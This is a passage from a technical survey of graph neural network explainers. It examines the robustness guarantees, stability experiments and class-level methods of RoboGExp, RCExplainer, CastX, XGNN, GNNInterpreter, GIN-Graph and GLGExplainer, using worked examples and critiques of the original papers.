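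There is an easier special case. *APPNP* is a type of GNN that first computes class scores for every node separately and then averages them, with weights from random walks that start at the node in question. Qiu and colleagues also limit the number of flips at any one node to $b$. They then compute the worst-case margin between label $l$ and another label $c$:

$$m^*_{l,c}(v)=\min_{E_k}\;\pi_{E_k}(v)^{\top}(Z_l-Z_c)$$

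$Z_l$ and $Z_c$ contain all the nodes' scores for the two labels, and $\pi_{E_k}(v)$ contains the weights after the flips $E_k$. If the margin is positive for every other label, no allowed set of flips can change the prediction. An algorithm can find the worst flips in polynomial time by repeatedly choosing the most harmful ones at each node. It enforces the limit $b$ but not the overall limit $k$, so it rejects a candidate witness whenever the worst set has more than $k$ flips, which may discard some valid witnesses.

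The check seems to cover only part of the definition, though. It looks for flips that push the whole graph away from label $l$, but a witness can also fail if flips push the rest of the graph towards $l$, as in the aldehyde example. Suppose the margin for $l$ is 2 with the witness and −0.5 without it. If a new edge to a node with a strong score for $l$ raises these to 2.3 and 0.4, the prediction stays $l$ even when the witness is removed, so the witness fails. The paper's proof assumes this can't happen, without any real argument.

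The algorithm for finding witnesses, *RoboGExp*, alternates between expanding and verifying:

1. Start with only the nodes whose predictions need explaining.
2. For one of these nodes, find the pairs outside the current witness whose flipping would bring the prediction closest to changing.
3. Add those pairs to the witness, where the definition no longer allows anyone to flip them.
4. Check the enlarged witness, then go on to the next node.
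5. If the check fails, return the whole graph, which counts as a trivial witness because there is nothing left outside it to change.

Step 3 makes the witness more robust partly by adding edges that would be dangerous to change, whether or not the GNN relied on them. A robust witness may therefore be harder to interpret than an ordinary explanation.

Qiu and colleagues tested RoboGExp on CiteSeer, a citation network in which the GNN predicts a paper's research area. They produced one explanation for a set of 20 papers, changed whether up to 20 pairs of nodes were connected, and produced a new explanation. Edit distance is the number of changes needed to turn the old explanation into the new one, divided by the size of the larger explanation.

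| Explainer | Edit distance (lower is better) | Fidelity+ (higher is better) | Fidelity− (lower is better) | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboGExp | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.05 | 66 |
| CF² | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 132 |
| CF-GNNExplainer | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.13 | 78 |

RoboGExp's explanations changed less than half as much as those of the other two methods, which look for counterfactuals without any guarantee. They were also the smallest, so protecting the weak points didn't make them too large here. An edit distance of 0.32 is consistent with the definition, which requires only that the old witness remain valid, not that a new search find it again.

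True witnesses for all 20 papers would have scored exactly 1 on Fidelity+ and 0 on Fidelity−. Qiu and colleagues explain that some nodes had no witness other than the whole graph. The experiments also used an ordinary three-layer graph convolutional network, not APPNP, so the efficient check doesn't apply. CiteSeer has about 5.5 million pairs of nodes, too many to try every way of flipping 20 of them. The tests used mainly deletions and did not search for the worst case. The results are therefore evidence of good average stability, but they don't establish the guarantee in the definition.

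A witness can be valid for more than one graph. In a case study, Qiu and colleagues took a mutagenic compound and two variants, each with one bond removed. RoboGExp found a single witness, containing the aldehyde, that was valid for all three, while CF² gave a different explanation for each variant. But these molecules differ by at most two bonds, whereas two mutagenic molecules from the same dataset may share hardly any structure.

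## Are explanations more stable when they are derived from many graphs at once?

RoboGExp's single witness covered three molecules that differed by a bond or two. RCExplainer derives its explanations from rules that a GNN applies to many graphs of a class. Bajaj, Chu and colleagues, who introduced it in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks*, argue that an explainer fitted to one graph at a time can fit that graph's noise. A rule that holds for hundreds of graphs should depend much less on the noise in any one of them.

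### Finding the boundaries

RCExplainer looks for these rules in the embedding space, where every graph is a point $h$. The GNN's final classifier turns $h$ into a score for each class. Bajaj and colleagues assume that this classifier is *piecewise linear*, which is true of networks with common activation functions such as ReLU (it replaces negative numbers with zero). A piecewise linear classifier applies one linear formula in each part of the space, so the boundaries between classes are made of flat pieces. These boundaries cut the space into *convex polytopes*, which have flat sides and no dents, and all graphs inside one polytope get the same class.

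In the worst case the number of boundaries grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so RCExplainer only samples some of them. It takes a graph and extends the local formula to where the top two classes would tie. If $m(h)$ is the gap between the two highest scores, the boundary is $w^\top x+b=0$ with

$$w=\nabla m(h),\qquad b=m(h)-w^\top h$$

For example, suppose embeddings have two coordinates, and the score for "mutagenic" minus the score for "harmless" is $h_1+2\max(0,h_2)-1$. A molecule with a nitro group is at (2, −1) and one with an amino group is at (0, 1). The gap is 1 for both, so the GNN labels both mutagenic. But the local formulas differ:

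| Molecule | Embedding | Local formula | Boundary | Value at the other molecule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitro | (2, −1) | $h_1-1$ | $h_1=1$ | −1 |
| Amino | (0, 1) | $h_1+2h_2-1$ | $h_1+2h_2=1$ | −1 |

Each molecule is on the wrong side of the other's boundary. With these two boundaries, no region can contain both molecules and exclude a harmless graph at (0, −1), so the mutagenic class needs two regions.

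### Choosing boundaries for a region

A *decision region* in RCExplainer is a polytope that covers many graphs of one class and few or none of any other. Let $N_+(P)$ be the number of right graphs (those that the GNN assigns to the class) inside the region formed by a set of boundaries $P$, and $N_-(P)$ the number of wrong ones. RCExplainer tries to solve

$$\max_{P}\;N_+(P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad N_-(P)\le\delta$$

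The tolerance $\delta$ is the number of wrong graphs that remain even when every sampled boundary is used. It can be above zero because the sample misses some boundaries.

Finding the best set is NP-hard, so RCExplainer adds boundaries one at a time. It starts from the whole space and always picks the boundary with the smallest value of

$$\frac{\text{right graphs lost}+\epsilon}{\text{wrong graphs removed}}$$

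Suppose the GNN labels 200 molecules mutagenic and 70 harmless, and RCExplainer is building a region for "mutagenic". Boundary 1 would remove 30 harmless molecules and 1 mutagenic one, while boundary 2 would remove 60 harmless molecules and 5 mutagenic ones.

| Boundary | Ratio at step 1 | Ratio at step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/30 ≈ 0.033 | already chosen |
| 2 | 5/60 ≈ 0.083 | 5/40 = 0.125 |

RCExplainer chooses boundary 1 first because it loses fewer right graphs for each wrong graph it removes, even though it removes only half as many wrong graphs in total. The ratios then need updating. If both boundaries remove the same 20 harmless molecules, boundary 2 now removes only 40 more. Adding it leaves a region with 194 mutagenic molecules and no harmless ones. When several boundaries lose no right graphs, their ratios would all be zero without the small constant $\epsilon$, which makes RCExplainer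 prefer the one that removes the most wrong graphs.

Six mutagenic molecules are still outside the region. RCExplainer sets aside the 194 molecules inside it and repeats the search on the remaining six until every graph in the class is in a region. Later regions may contain few molecules, and a rule shared by six molecules protects much less against noise than one shared by 194.

Bajaj and colleagues sample 50 boundaries per class and report that a subset of these covers every graph in the class. Their appendix doesn't give the number of regions per class or the number of graphs in each region, so it is hard to tell how widely graphs shared the GNNs' rules.

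They also try to prove that the problem is *submodular*, a diminishing-returns property that makes greedy methods work well. The proof assumes that a new boundary can only shrink the region, but they define the region as the polytope with the most right graphs, and a new boundary can change which polytope that is. If one boundary splits 100 right graphs into 55 and 45, and another splits the 55 into 28 and 27, the largest group is now the 45 that were outside the region before. The greedy choice still seems sensible, but this proof doesn't support it.

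Most of this procedure is unnecessary if the final classifier is a single linear layer. The score gap then has the same formula everywhere, so with two classes every graph gives the same boundary. Each class then has one region, the half of the space where the GNN predicts it.

### Training the explainer

RCExplainer then trains a small network on many graphs. Like PGExplainer's network, it scores each edge from the vectors of its two end nodes. The loss incorporates the regions.

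Let $B_i(G)=w_i^\top h(G)+b_i$, where $i$ runs over the boundaries of the region that contains $G$. The sign of $B_i$ gives the side of the boundary, and its size is proportional to the distance. For each graph, RCExplainer makes two weighted copies. In $G_S$, which stands for the explanation alone, each edge has its score $M_{ij}$ as its weight. In $G_R$, which stands for the graph without the explanation, the weight is $1-M_{ij}$. The main terms of the loss are

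$$L_{\text{same}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma\big(-B_i(G)\,B_i(G_S)\big),\qquad L_{\text{opp}}=\min_i\;\sigma\big(B_i(G)\,B_i(G_R)\big)$$

$L_{\text{same}}$ is small when the explanation alone is on the same side of every boundary as the full graph. $L_{\text{opp}}$ is small when the rest of the graph is on the opposite side of at least one boundary, and so outside the region.

As an illustration, take a region with two boundaries and a molecule with $B_1=2$ and $B_2=1$:

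| Explanation | $B_1, B_2$ for the explanation alone | $B_1, B_2$ for the rest | $L_{\text{same}}$ | $L_{\text{opp}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitro group | 1.5, 0.8 | −1.0, 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Carbon ring | −0.5, 0.2 | 1.8, 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The full loss is $\lambda L_{\text{same}}+(1-\lambda)L_{\text{opp}}$ plus a size penalty and a term that pushes each edge score towards 0 or 1. For graph classification, Bajaj and colleagues set $\lambda=0.1$, so the loss mostly rewards explanations whose removal takes the graph out of its region. The weighted sum of the two main terms is 0.13 for the nitro group and 0.70 for the ring.

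When a class has several regions, a graph can leave one of them and still get the same prediction. In the two-coordinate example, suppose a molecule has both a nitro and an amino group and is in the nitro region. Removing the nitro group might move it to (0, 1), where the amino molecule is. It has then crossed the boundary $h_1=1$, so $L_{\text{opp}}$ is low, but the explanation isn't counterfactual because the GNN still predicts "mutagenic".

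RCExplainer doesn't use the boundaries after training, so they can affect stability only through what the scoring network learned from them. To explain a new graph, RCExplainer scores its edges and keeps those above 0.5. This took about 0.01 seconds per molecule on Mutagenicity, the same as PGExplainer and over a hundred times faster than GNNExplainer. Bajaj and colleagues don't prove any limit on how much an explanation can change, so the case for stability depends on their experiments.

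### The noise test

Bajaj and colleagues added random noise to graphs from Mutagenicity, BA-2Motifs and NCI1, altering up to 30% of the nodes and edges without changing the prediction. They computed the AUC for the original top eight edges and averaged it over ten runs. Only edges in the noisy graph count, so an explainer is not penalized when the noise deletes one of its original edges.

RCExplainer's AUC curve was the highest on all three datasets, and GNNExplainer's was the lowest on most of them. The results were similar for the top four and top twelve edges. CF-GNNExplainer, which also looks for counterfactuals but fits each graph separately, did worse than RCExplainer, so looking for counterfactuals isn't enough to produce RCExplainer's stability.

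Bajaj and colleagues also compared the most important nodes before and after the noise, so that they could include SubgraphX and PGM-Explainer, which don't provide edge weights. RCExplainer again did best, even though it had to derive its node scores from its edge scores. SubgraphX and PGM-Explainer both fit each graph separately.

PGExplainer nearly matched RCExplainer on Mutagenicity but fell well behind on BA-2Motifs and NCI1. According to Bajaj and colleagues, this is because Mutagenicity's graphs share many structures, such as carbon rings, while graphs in the other two datasets share very few.

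That reason doesn't fit the datasets very well. NCI1 also consists of molecules, and they have more rings than those in Mutagenicity. The number of independent rings in a connected graph is its number of edges minus its number of nodes, plus one. The average sizes in the paper's appendix give about $30.77-30.32+1\approx1.5$ rings per molecule in Mutagenicity and $32.30-29.87+1\approx3.4$ in NCI1, although NCI1's rings may form more varied structures. In BA-2Motifs, every graph contains one of two motifs, so each motif appears in half the dataset.

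### Do the boundaries make the difference?

PGExplainer and RCExplainer both train on many graphs, so comparing them with GNNExplainer can't separate the effect of shared training from the effect of the boundaries. Bajaj and colleagues therefore built a version of RCExplainer called RCExp-NoLDB, which trains the same network on many graphs but without decision regions. Its loss uses the GNN's probabilities directly, rewarding a high probability of the original class for the explanation alone and a low one for the rest of the graph. RCExplainer was clearly more robust than this version on BA-2Motifs and NCI1, and had higher fidelity.

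This ablation is the best evidence that the boundaries help, but the two versions also differ in the shape of their loss. All three datasets have two classes, so if the GNN's classifier was a single linear layer, there was only one boundary, and the probability of the original class is exactly $\sigma(B)$. Both versions then compute their losses from the same number $B$. The advantage could come from the sigmoid in RCExplainer's loss, which flattens out once a graph is far from the boundary.

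The benchmark by Kosan and colleagues gives another reason for doubt. They describe their classifier as having one layer, and all their graph datasets have two classes. If that layer is linear, RCExplainer could use only one boundary. They also switched off $L_{\text{opp}}$ when comparing RCExplainer with other explainers that look for sufficient subgraphs. Even so, RCExplainer was the most consistent across random seeds on five of six datasets. The table adds three more explainers to the earlier comparison of average Jaccard similarity between seeds. TAGExplainer trains on many graphs, unlike CF².

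| Dataset | PGExplainer | TAGExplainer | RCExplainer | CF² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| NCI1 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| MUTAG | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| AIDS | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Proteins | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| IMDB-B | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.32 |

Kosan and colleagues suspect that the decision regions make RCExplainer more robust. But RCExplainer had only one boundary on Proteins, where it scored 0.88 and PGExplainer only 0.42, so a collection of regions can't explain that gap. One possible cause is that PGExplainer samples random edge weights during training, whereas RCExplainer uses its scores directly.

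Training on many graphs doesn't ensure consistency between runs, as the comparison of CF² with PGExplainer already suggested. The similarity between TAGExplainer's explanations on MUTAG ranged from 0.36 to 0.72, depending on the pair of seeds. Training on many graphs seems to help more reliably against noise in the graph. But the benchmark gives explainers trained this way an advantage, because Kosan and colleagues computed the main results on whole datasets, including the 80% of graphs used for training.

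### What the graphs in a region share

A decision region is a set of inequalities on the embedding, and it doesn't name a subgraph that its members have in common. A nitro molecule and an amino molecule could be in the same region if the GNN maps them to nearby points. RCExplainer would then use the same boundaries for both but mark different bonds. The GNN treats the two molecules alike in its last step, and the explanations still have to be read one molecule at a time. (Whether a shared region could count as a class-level explanation is a separate question.)

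Sometimes a boundary corresponds to a recognisable pattern. Bajaj and colleagues built a dataset with three classes in which every graph contains two motifs and any two classes share one motif. They used RCExplainer to explain a graph from class 1 twice, with a single boundary each time. With the boundary between classes 1 and 2, it marked the motif that class 2 lacks, and with the boundary between classes 1 and 3, it marked the other motif. They saw the same behaviour for graphs from the other classes. So two different explanations of the same prediction can both be correct, depending on which other class the graph is compared with. But every boundary in this dataset has a known motif, which isn't true of real molecules.

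When Kosan and colleagues ran RCExplainer in counterfactual mode, it also failed to find a counterfactual for many test graphs: 40% on Mutagenicity, 72% on IMDB-B, 91% on AIDS and 96% on Proteins. These failures are consistent with the high fidelity in the original paper, which measured how much the predicted class's probability dropped after removing roughly 5% to 25% of the edges. Kosan and colleagues required the class to change. RCExplainer's successful counterfactuals in their tests removed about one edge. Their stability scores for counterfactuals include only graphs for which both runs succeeded, so the Proteins score covers a very small minority of the graphs.

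The noise in all these tests was random or close to it. Kosan and colleagues also applied a published attack on graph classifiers, but allowed it only one query, so it could hardly search for harmful edits. They label the results as random edge flips. Training on many graphs didn't protect PGExplainer from the fragility attack on MUTAG, where it did no better than GNNExplainer. RCExplainer may do better against such an attack, but results from random noise can't show whether it does.

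### CastX and its cohorts

In 2026, Yu, Chen and colleagues proposed *CastX*, which derives explanations from a *cohort* of graphs instead of a single one. The cohort contains altered copies of the graph being explained, not other molecules of the same class. CastX makes each copy by randomly adding and removing edges while keeping the graph connected and its degree distribution similar. Yu and colleagues tried cohorts of up to 30 copies, each with 80% or 90% of the original edges and at most three new ones.

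CastX measures how much deleting an edge changes the GNN's output, averaged over the cohort. In causal inference, this is a *conditional average treatment effect* (CATE), with the deletion as the treatment. The effect on the original graph alone is the *individual treatment effect* (ITE).

An agent trained by reinforcement learning then deletes edges one by one. At each step its reward is

$$R=\text{CATE}-\lambda\,\text{Var}(\text{CATE})\pm1$$

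The CATE is close to zero for an edge that hardly matters and negative for an edge that supports the prediction. The variance term discourages deletions whose effect is uncertain. The agent gains 1 if the GNN still predicts the correct label from the remaining graph and loses 1 if it doesn't. Yu and colleagues train the agent on many graphs, so CastX pools information through both the edited copies and the shared agent.

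In their opening example, deleting a carbon–carbon bond has an ITE of 0.35 in a mutagenic molecule but a CATE of only 0.03 across its cohort. They conclude that the bond is spurious and that the two nitro groups are the real cause, which agrees with the chemistry. But deleting the bond did change the GNN's output for the original molecule by 0.35, so the GNN is sensitive to it there. The CATE measures how sensitive the GNN would be to that bond in a typical variant of the molecule. An explanation can become more accurate about typical variants and less faithful to the original prediction.

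Yu and colleagues give two theoretical arguments for averaging. The first splits the GNN's output for each graph into a part $g(S)$, which depends on a pattern $S$ shared across graphs, and an individual part that averages out to zero. It assumes that deleting an edge doesn't change $g(S)$. That can't be right for an edge inside $S$, since damaging the shared pattern should change the output. If the assumption did hold, every edge's CATE would approach zero as the cohort grew, and CastX couldn't distinguish important edges from unimportant ones.

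The second argument concerns variance. If an edge's effect has variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $n$ copies, and the effects in any two copies have correlation $\rho$, then

$$\text{Var}(\text{CATE})=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+\frac{n-1}{n}\,\rho\,\sigma^2$$

This variance is never larger than $\sigma^2$, so averaging can't reduce stability. How much it helps depends on $\rho$. With ten copies, the variance falls to 10% of its original value if $\rho=0$, to 55% if $\rho=0.5$, and only to 91% if $\rho=0.9$. Since all the copies come from one graph and keep most of its edges, a high correlation seems likely. Adding more copies can't overcome this correlation, because the variance never falls below $\rho\sigma^2$.

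### Testing each edge

CastX also runs a statistical test on each edge. The null hypothesis is that deleting the edge has no effect on the GNN's output. The test has four steps:

1. Compute the GNN's output for every copy in the cohort, with and without the edge.
2. Take the absolute difference between the two averages.
3. Pool all the outputs, shuffle them into two random groups of equal size, and compute the difference again. Repeat this many times.
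4. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a difference at least as large as the real one. CastX keeps the edge if this is below 0.1.

In one molecule, CastX deleted two carbon–hydrogen bonds, a carbon–carbon bond and a carbon–nitrogen bond, with p-values of 0.62, 0.78, 0.50 and 0.12. It stopped at the next candidate, an oxygen–nitrogen bond, because the p-value of 0.076 was below the threshold of 0.1. Yu and colleagues value the test because it gives a stopping point without any knowledge of chemistry. But the result depends on the threshold, and at 0.15 CastX would have kept the carbon–nitrogen bond too.

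Shuffling all the outputs together ignores that they come in pairs, one with the edge and one without it for each copy. Suppose the outputs for five copies are 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50 with the edge, and deleting it lowers each by 0.05. Of the 252 ways to divide the ten numbers into two groups of five, 174 give a difference of at least 0.05, so the p-value is 0.69 and CastX deletes the edge. A paired test would swap outputs only within each copy. Only 2 of the 32 possible combinations of swaps give a difference that large, so the p-value would be 0.06 and the edge would stay. CastX's test can therefore miss an edge that has the same effect in every copy because the copies differ.

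The p-value also depends on the cohort size, which can be chosen freely. With one copy, both ways of dividing the two outputs give the same difference, so the p-value is always 1. With thousands of copies, even a tiny average effect would become significant. A low p-value shows that an edge's average effect stands out from the variation among the copies, but not that the effect is large.

### How CastX performed

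Yu and colleagues tested CastX on Mutagenicity, REDDIT-5K (discussion networks) and Visual Genome (graphs of objects in photographs). They measured how often the GNN made the same prediction when given the top 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the edges, and summarised the results in a single score with a maximum of 1.

Their comparison includes RC-Explainer, a different method from RCExplainer despite the similar name. It comes from *Reinforced Causal Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) and builds an explanation by adding one edge at a time, with a reward for each edge's effect on the prediction given the edges already chosen. Unlike RCExplainer, it doesn't use decision regions.

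| Dataset | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | RC-Explainer | CastX with ITE | CastX with CATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| REDDIT-5K | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Visual Genome | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

The last two columns isolate the effect of the cohort, which adds 0.02 or 0.03. Without the cohort, CastX still keeps most of its lead over GNNExplainer and PGExplainer on Mutagenicity and Visual Genome.

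Yu and colleagues also checked whether explanations differ between classes, using the rank correlation between the explanation for the predicted class and the one for another class. Lower is better, since an explainer that marks the same ring for every class would score 1. CastX had the lowest correlation on Mutagenicity (0.16, against 0.20 for PGExplainer and 0.69 for GNNExplainer) and on Visual Genome, but PGExplainer had a lower one on REDDIT-5K (0.15, against 0.24 for CastX). CastX therefore doesn't get its results by giving every class the same explanation.

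The CastX paper tests robustness by adding 10% random edges to the graphs, and separately by removing 10% of the edges. On Visual Genome, CastX's score fell by 1.01% in both tests. The paper reports average falls of 3.47% and 5.21% for the other explainers, and larger fluctuations for the version of CastX that uses the ITE.

These tests compare how sufficient the explanations are before and after the noise, not whether they contain the same edges. The noise also closely resembles the random edits that CastX uses to build its cohorts, so CastX had already been exposed to this kind of change, unlike most of the other explainers.

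## How can one explanation describe a whole class of graphs?

RCExplainer and CastX draw on many graphs, but each explanation they return is a set of edges in one molecule. A class-level explanation, such as "nitro groups lead this GNN to predict 'mutagenic'", is a claim about the whole class, and a chemist can check it by counting molecules.

### What to count

Take a pattern $P$, the set $C$ of graphs that the GNN assigns to class $c$, and the set $R$ of all other graphs in the dataset. A good pattern occurs in most of $C$ (*coverage*) and in little of $R$ (*discrimination*):

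$$\text{coverage}=\frac{|\{G\in C: P\subseteq G\}|}{|C|},\qquad \text{false matches}=\frac{|\{G\in R: P\subseteq G\}|}{|R|}$$

The GNN must also use the pattern, which is the faithfulness requirement. To test this, delete $P$ from the graphs in $C$ that contain it and count how many leave the class. Then attach $P$ to the graphs in $R$ that lack it and count how many enter the class:

$$\text{removal}=\frac{|\{G\in C_P:\hat y(G\setminus P)\neq c\}|}{|C_P|},\qquad \text{addition}=\frac{|\{G\in R_{\bar P}:\hat y(G\oplus P)=c\}|}{|R_{\bar P}|}$$

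Here $C_P$ contains the graphs in $C$ that have the pattern $P$, $R_{\bar P}$ contains the graphs in $R$ that don't, and $G\oplus P$ is the graph $G$ with $P$ attached.

Suppose the GNN labels 200 molecules mutagenic and 100 harmless. With invented figures, five candidate explanations of "mutagenic" might score as follows.

| Pattern | Coverage | False matches | Removal | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
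| Carbon ring | 95% | 80% | 10% | 5% |
| Two fused rings | 75% | 10% | 5% | 3% |
| Nitro group | 60% | 10% | 80% | 85% |
| Three nitro groups | 4% | 0% | 100% | 99% |
| Nitro or amino group | 90% | 25% | 75% | 80% |

Carbon rings cover nearly the whole class but are almost as common outside it. Fused rings cover much of the class and have few false matches, but they hardly affect the GNN's prediction. They tend to occur in the same molecules as nitro groups, so anyone who only compared frequencies between the classes would report them as an explanation. Three nitro groups are almost certain to produce the prediction, but only eight of the 200 molecules have them.

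The nitro group alone is a faithful and fairly distinctive explanation, but it leaves 80 mutagenic molecules unexplained. Allowing an amino group as an alternative raises coverage to 90%. However, an "or" can add false matches but not remove them, so a good rule may also need an "and" or a "not".

Some methods build class-level patterns from instance-level explanations, and only these methods can inherit the instability of those explanations. Other methods can still give different results from run to run because of their own randomness.

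### Growing a graph edge by edge

The earliest class-level explainer for GNNs doesn't use real graphs at all. Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *XGNN*, search for the graph with the highest predicted probability of the class:

$$G^*=\arg\max_G P(f(G)=c)$$

Researchers had already done this for image classifiers by adjusting pixels with gradients. An edge is either present or absent, so XGNN uses reinforcement learning instead. An agent starts from a single node, such as a carbon atom, and adds one edge at a time, either between two existing nodes or to a new atom. Its reward at step $t$ is

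$$R_t=\Big(p_t-\frac1\ell\Big)+\lambda_1\,\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(p^{(i)}_{\text{final}}-\frac1\ell\Big)+\lambda_2R_{\text{rules}}$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of the class for the unfinished graph and $\ell$ is the number of classes. To get the middle term, the agent completes the graph $m$ times and averages the results. The last term penalises graphs that break rules such as the maximum number of bonds for each element.

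Suppose there are two classes, the unfinished graph has a probability of 0.70 for the target class, and ten completed versions average 0.90. With $\lambda_1=1$, the reward is $(0.70-0.50)+(0.90-0.50)=0.60$. If the new edge gave a carbon atom in a molecule a fifth neighbour, XGNN would set the reward to −1 and remove the edge.

For a GNN trained on MUTAG, the mutagenic graphs that XGNN generated from a starting carbon atom often contained carbon rings and nitro groups. The harmless graphs XGNN generated often contained chlorine, and the GNN always labelled graphs as harmless if they combined chlorine, bromine and fluorine. But XGNN also generated graphs with chlorine that the GNN labelled mutagenic. Yuan and colleagues treat this as a possible fault in the GNN. It could just as well be a fault in the summary, because a few graphs with very high "harmless" scores don't establish that chlorine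 makes a molecule harmless.

XGNN takes no instance explanations as input. The graph it generates may not occur in any real input, in which case its coverage is zero. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs may not be real compounds, since the only chemical rule they impose is the limit on bonds. Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues add in *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis* that the meaning of such a graph isn't always clear, so users have to interpret it themselves and may read their own biases into it.

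### Staying close to the real graphs

*GNNInterpreter* answers the objection with a second term in the objective:

$$\max_G\;\phi_c(G)+\mu\cos\big(\psi(G),\bar\psi_c\big)$$

Here $\phi_c$ is the GNN's score for the class before it becomes a probability, $\psi(G)$ is the graph's embedding, and $\bar\psi_c$ is the average embedding of the training graphs in the class. The weight $\mu$ determines how strongly the method pulls the generated graph towards that average.

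Instead of growing a graph, GNNInterpreter learns a probability for every possible edge. Like GNNExplainer, it replaces the yes-or-no edge with a number between 0 and 1 so that it can use gradients:

$$\tilde a_{ij}=\sigma\Big(\frac{\omega_{ij}+\log\epsilon-\log(1-\epsilon)}{\tau}\Big)$$

The parameter $\omega_{ij}$ determines the edge's probability, $\epsilon$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and $\tau$ is a *temperature*. An edge with even odds has $\omega_{ij}=0$, and if $\epsilon=0.7$, its weight is 0.70 at a temperature of 1 and 0.99 at a temperature of 0.2. Low temperatures therefore make edge weights nearly binary. Since the formula is smooth, gradients can pass through it and adjust $\omega_{ij}$. Node types work in a similar way, and further terms keep the graph small and connected. On MUTAG, this method took 12 seconds per class, compared with 128 for XGNN.

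Without the similarity term, the graph for the mutagenic class got a much higher score but contained no nitro groups, compared with five when the term was included. The paper describes the graph with five as a better explanation than XGNN's graph with one. This seems doubtful, because maximising a score tends to exaggerate the features that raise it. Five nitro groups have 15 atoms and an average MUTAG molecule has only 18, so few real molecules could contain the pattern.

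An average embedding can also be a poor guide when a class has several patterns. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the nitro molecule was at (2, −1) and the amino molecule at (0, 1). Their average, (1, 0), is on the boundary of the mutagenic class. The cosine similarity to this average is 0.89 for the nitro molecule and 0 for the amino molecule, so the similarity term would favour nitro groups over amino groups.

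GNNInterpreter uses the training graphs' embeddings but not instance explanations. The graphs it generates can be unrealistic and still reveal something true about the GNN. They showed that the paper's motif classifier, described earlier, also accepted the wrong motifs. For another of the motifs, House-X, the generated graph suggested that the GNN's decision depended only on how many neighbours of each colour a node had. To test this, GNNInterpreter attached eight other motifs that fit the rule to the same 5,000 base graphs. For each motif, the GNN labelled between 2,749 and 4,403 of the resulting graphs "House-X", compared with 4,990 for the real House-X motif. This addition test supports the inferred rule better than a match with the planted motif would have.

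### A second network to judge realism

Similarity to the average embedding doesn't guarantee a meaningful graph. *GIN-Graph* (Yue, Qu and Gan, 2025) shows two graphs generated for the harmless class of MUTAG, both with a class probability of nearly 100% and a cosine similarity above 0.9. In the first, almost every node connects to every other node, and the second is a long chain.

GIN-Graph therefore uses a *generative adversarial network*, in which a generator turns random numbers into graphs and a *discriminator* learns to distinguish them from real ones. The generator's usual loss falls when the discriminator classifies its graphs as real. GIN-Graph adds a second loss, which falls when the GNN assigns the graphs to the target class, and trains the generator on both together.

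Yue and colleagues also reject graphs with an unusual number of edges per node, $x$. They compare $x$ with its mean $\mu_x$ and standard deviation $\sigma_x$ among real graphs of the class, and combine the result with the embedding similarity $s$ and the class probability $p$:

$$v=\sqrt[3]{s\,p\,d},\qquad d=\exp\Big(-\frac{(x-\mu_x)^2}{2\sigma_x^2}\Big)$$

For harmless MUTAG molecules, the ratio of edges to nodes, $x$, has a mean of 1.12 and a standard deviation of 0.044. The formula excludes chains and near-complete graphs, but it also penalizes small molecules. Any molecule with exactly one ring has as many edges as nodes, so $x=1$ and $d\approx0.024$. Even with perfect similarity and probability, its score can't exceed 0.29. A nitro group on its own has two edges and three nodes, so a similar filter for the mutagenic class would reject the pattern chemists expect.

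GIN-Graph's best graphs scored higher than GNNInterpreter's for nearly every class on four datasets. For example, GIN-Graph's top hundred graphs for the mutagenic class averaged 0.88, compared with 0.42 for GNNInterpreter's. This is partly because the score is higher for graphs with a realistic number of edges per node, which GNNInterpreter doesn't optimise for. On MUTAG, neither method's graphs showed that both nitro and amino groups are evidence of mutagenicity.

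Yue and colleagues also ran a removal test on whole classes in the artificial Motif dataset. The GNN identified the four motif classes with at least 99% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 0% and 0.17% after they deleted the motifs, so the motifs were necessary. However, the embedding of a motif on its own was far from the embeddings of the graphs that contained it, because those graphs have more than 50 nodes and the motif has four or five. A method that pulls its output towards typical embeddings will therefore struggle to produce the motif alone, even when that is the right explanation.

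For such datasets, GIN-Graph first prunes the training graphs by repeatedly deleting a tenth of the nodes and checking the prediction. As described in the paper, the method accepts a deletion if the predicted probability falls, which must be backwards if the aim is to keep what the GNN uses. With pruning, GIN-Graph generated all four motifs. On MUTAG, pruning tended to preserve nitro groups but could break carbon rings.

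With pruning switched on, GIN-Graph's generator learns from pruned graphs, the parts of graphs that remain after deleting what the prediction doesn't depend on. These fragments are close to instance explanations, though GIN-Graph doesn't take instance explanations from another explainer. A different sequence of random deletions could give the generator different fragments to learn from.

### From instance explanations to a logical rule

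A generated graph can't express "nitro or amino, but not both". Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2022), in *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts*, introduced *GLGExplainer*, which produces rules of this kind from the explanations of many graphs:

1. PGExplainer gives every edge in every graph a weight. A threshold removes the low-weight edges, which leaves one or more connected pieces per graph.
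2. A small GNN turns each piece into a vector of ten numbers. GLGExplainer assigns each vector to the nearest of several learned *prototypes*, so each prototype represents a cluster of similar pieces, or a *concept*.
3. Each graph becomes a list of the concepts that occur in it. The nitro molecule might become "nitro group: yes, other: yes".
4. Another small network learns to reproduce the original GNN's predictions from these lists. GLGExplainer reads a logical formula off this network.

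The second, third and fourth steps train together, so pieces end up in the same cluster if they help predict the same output, whether or not they look alike.

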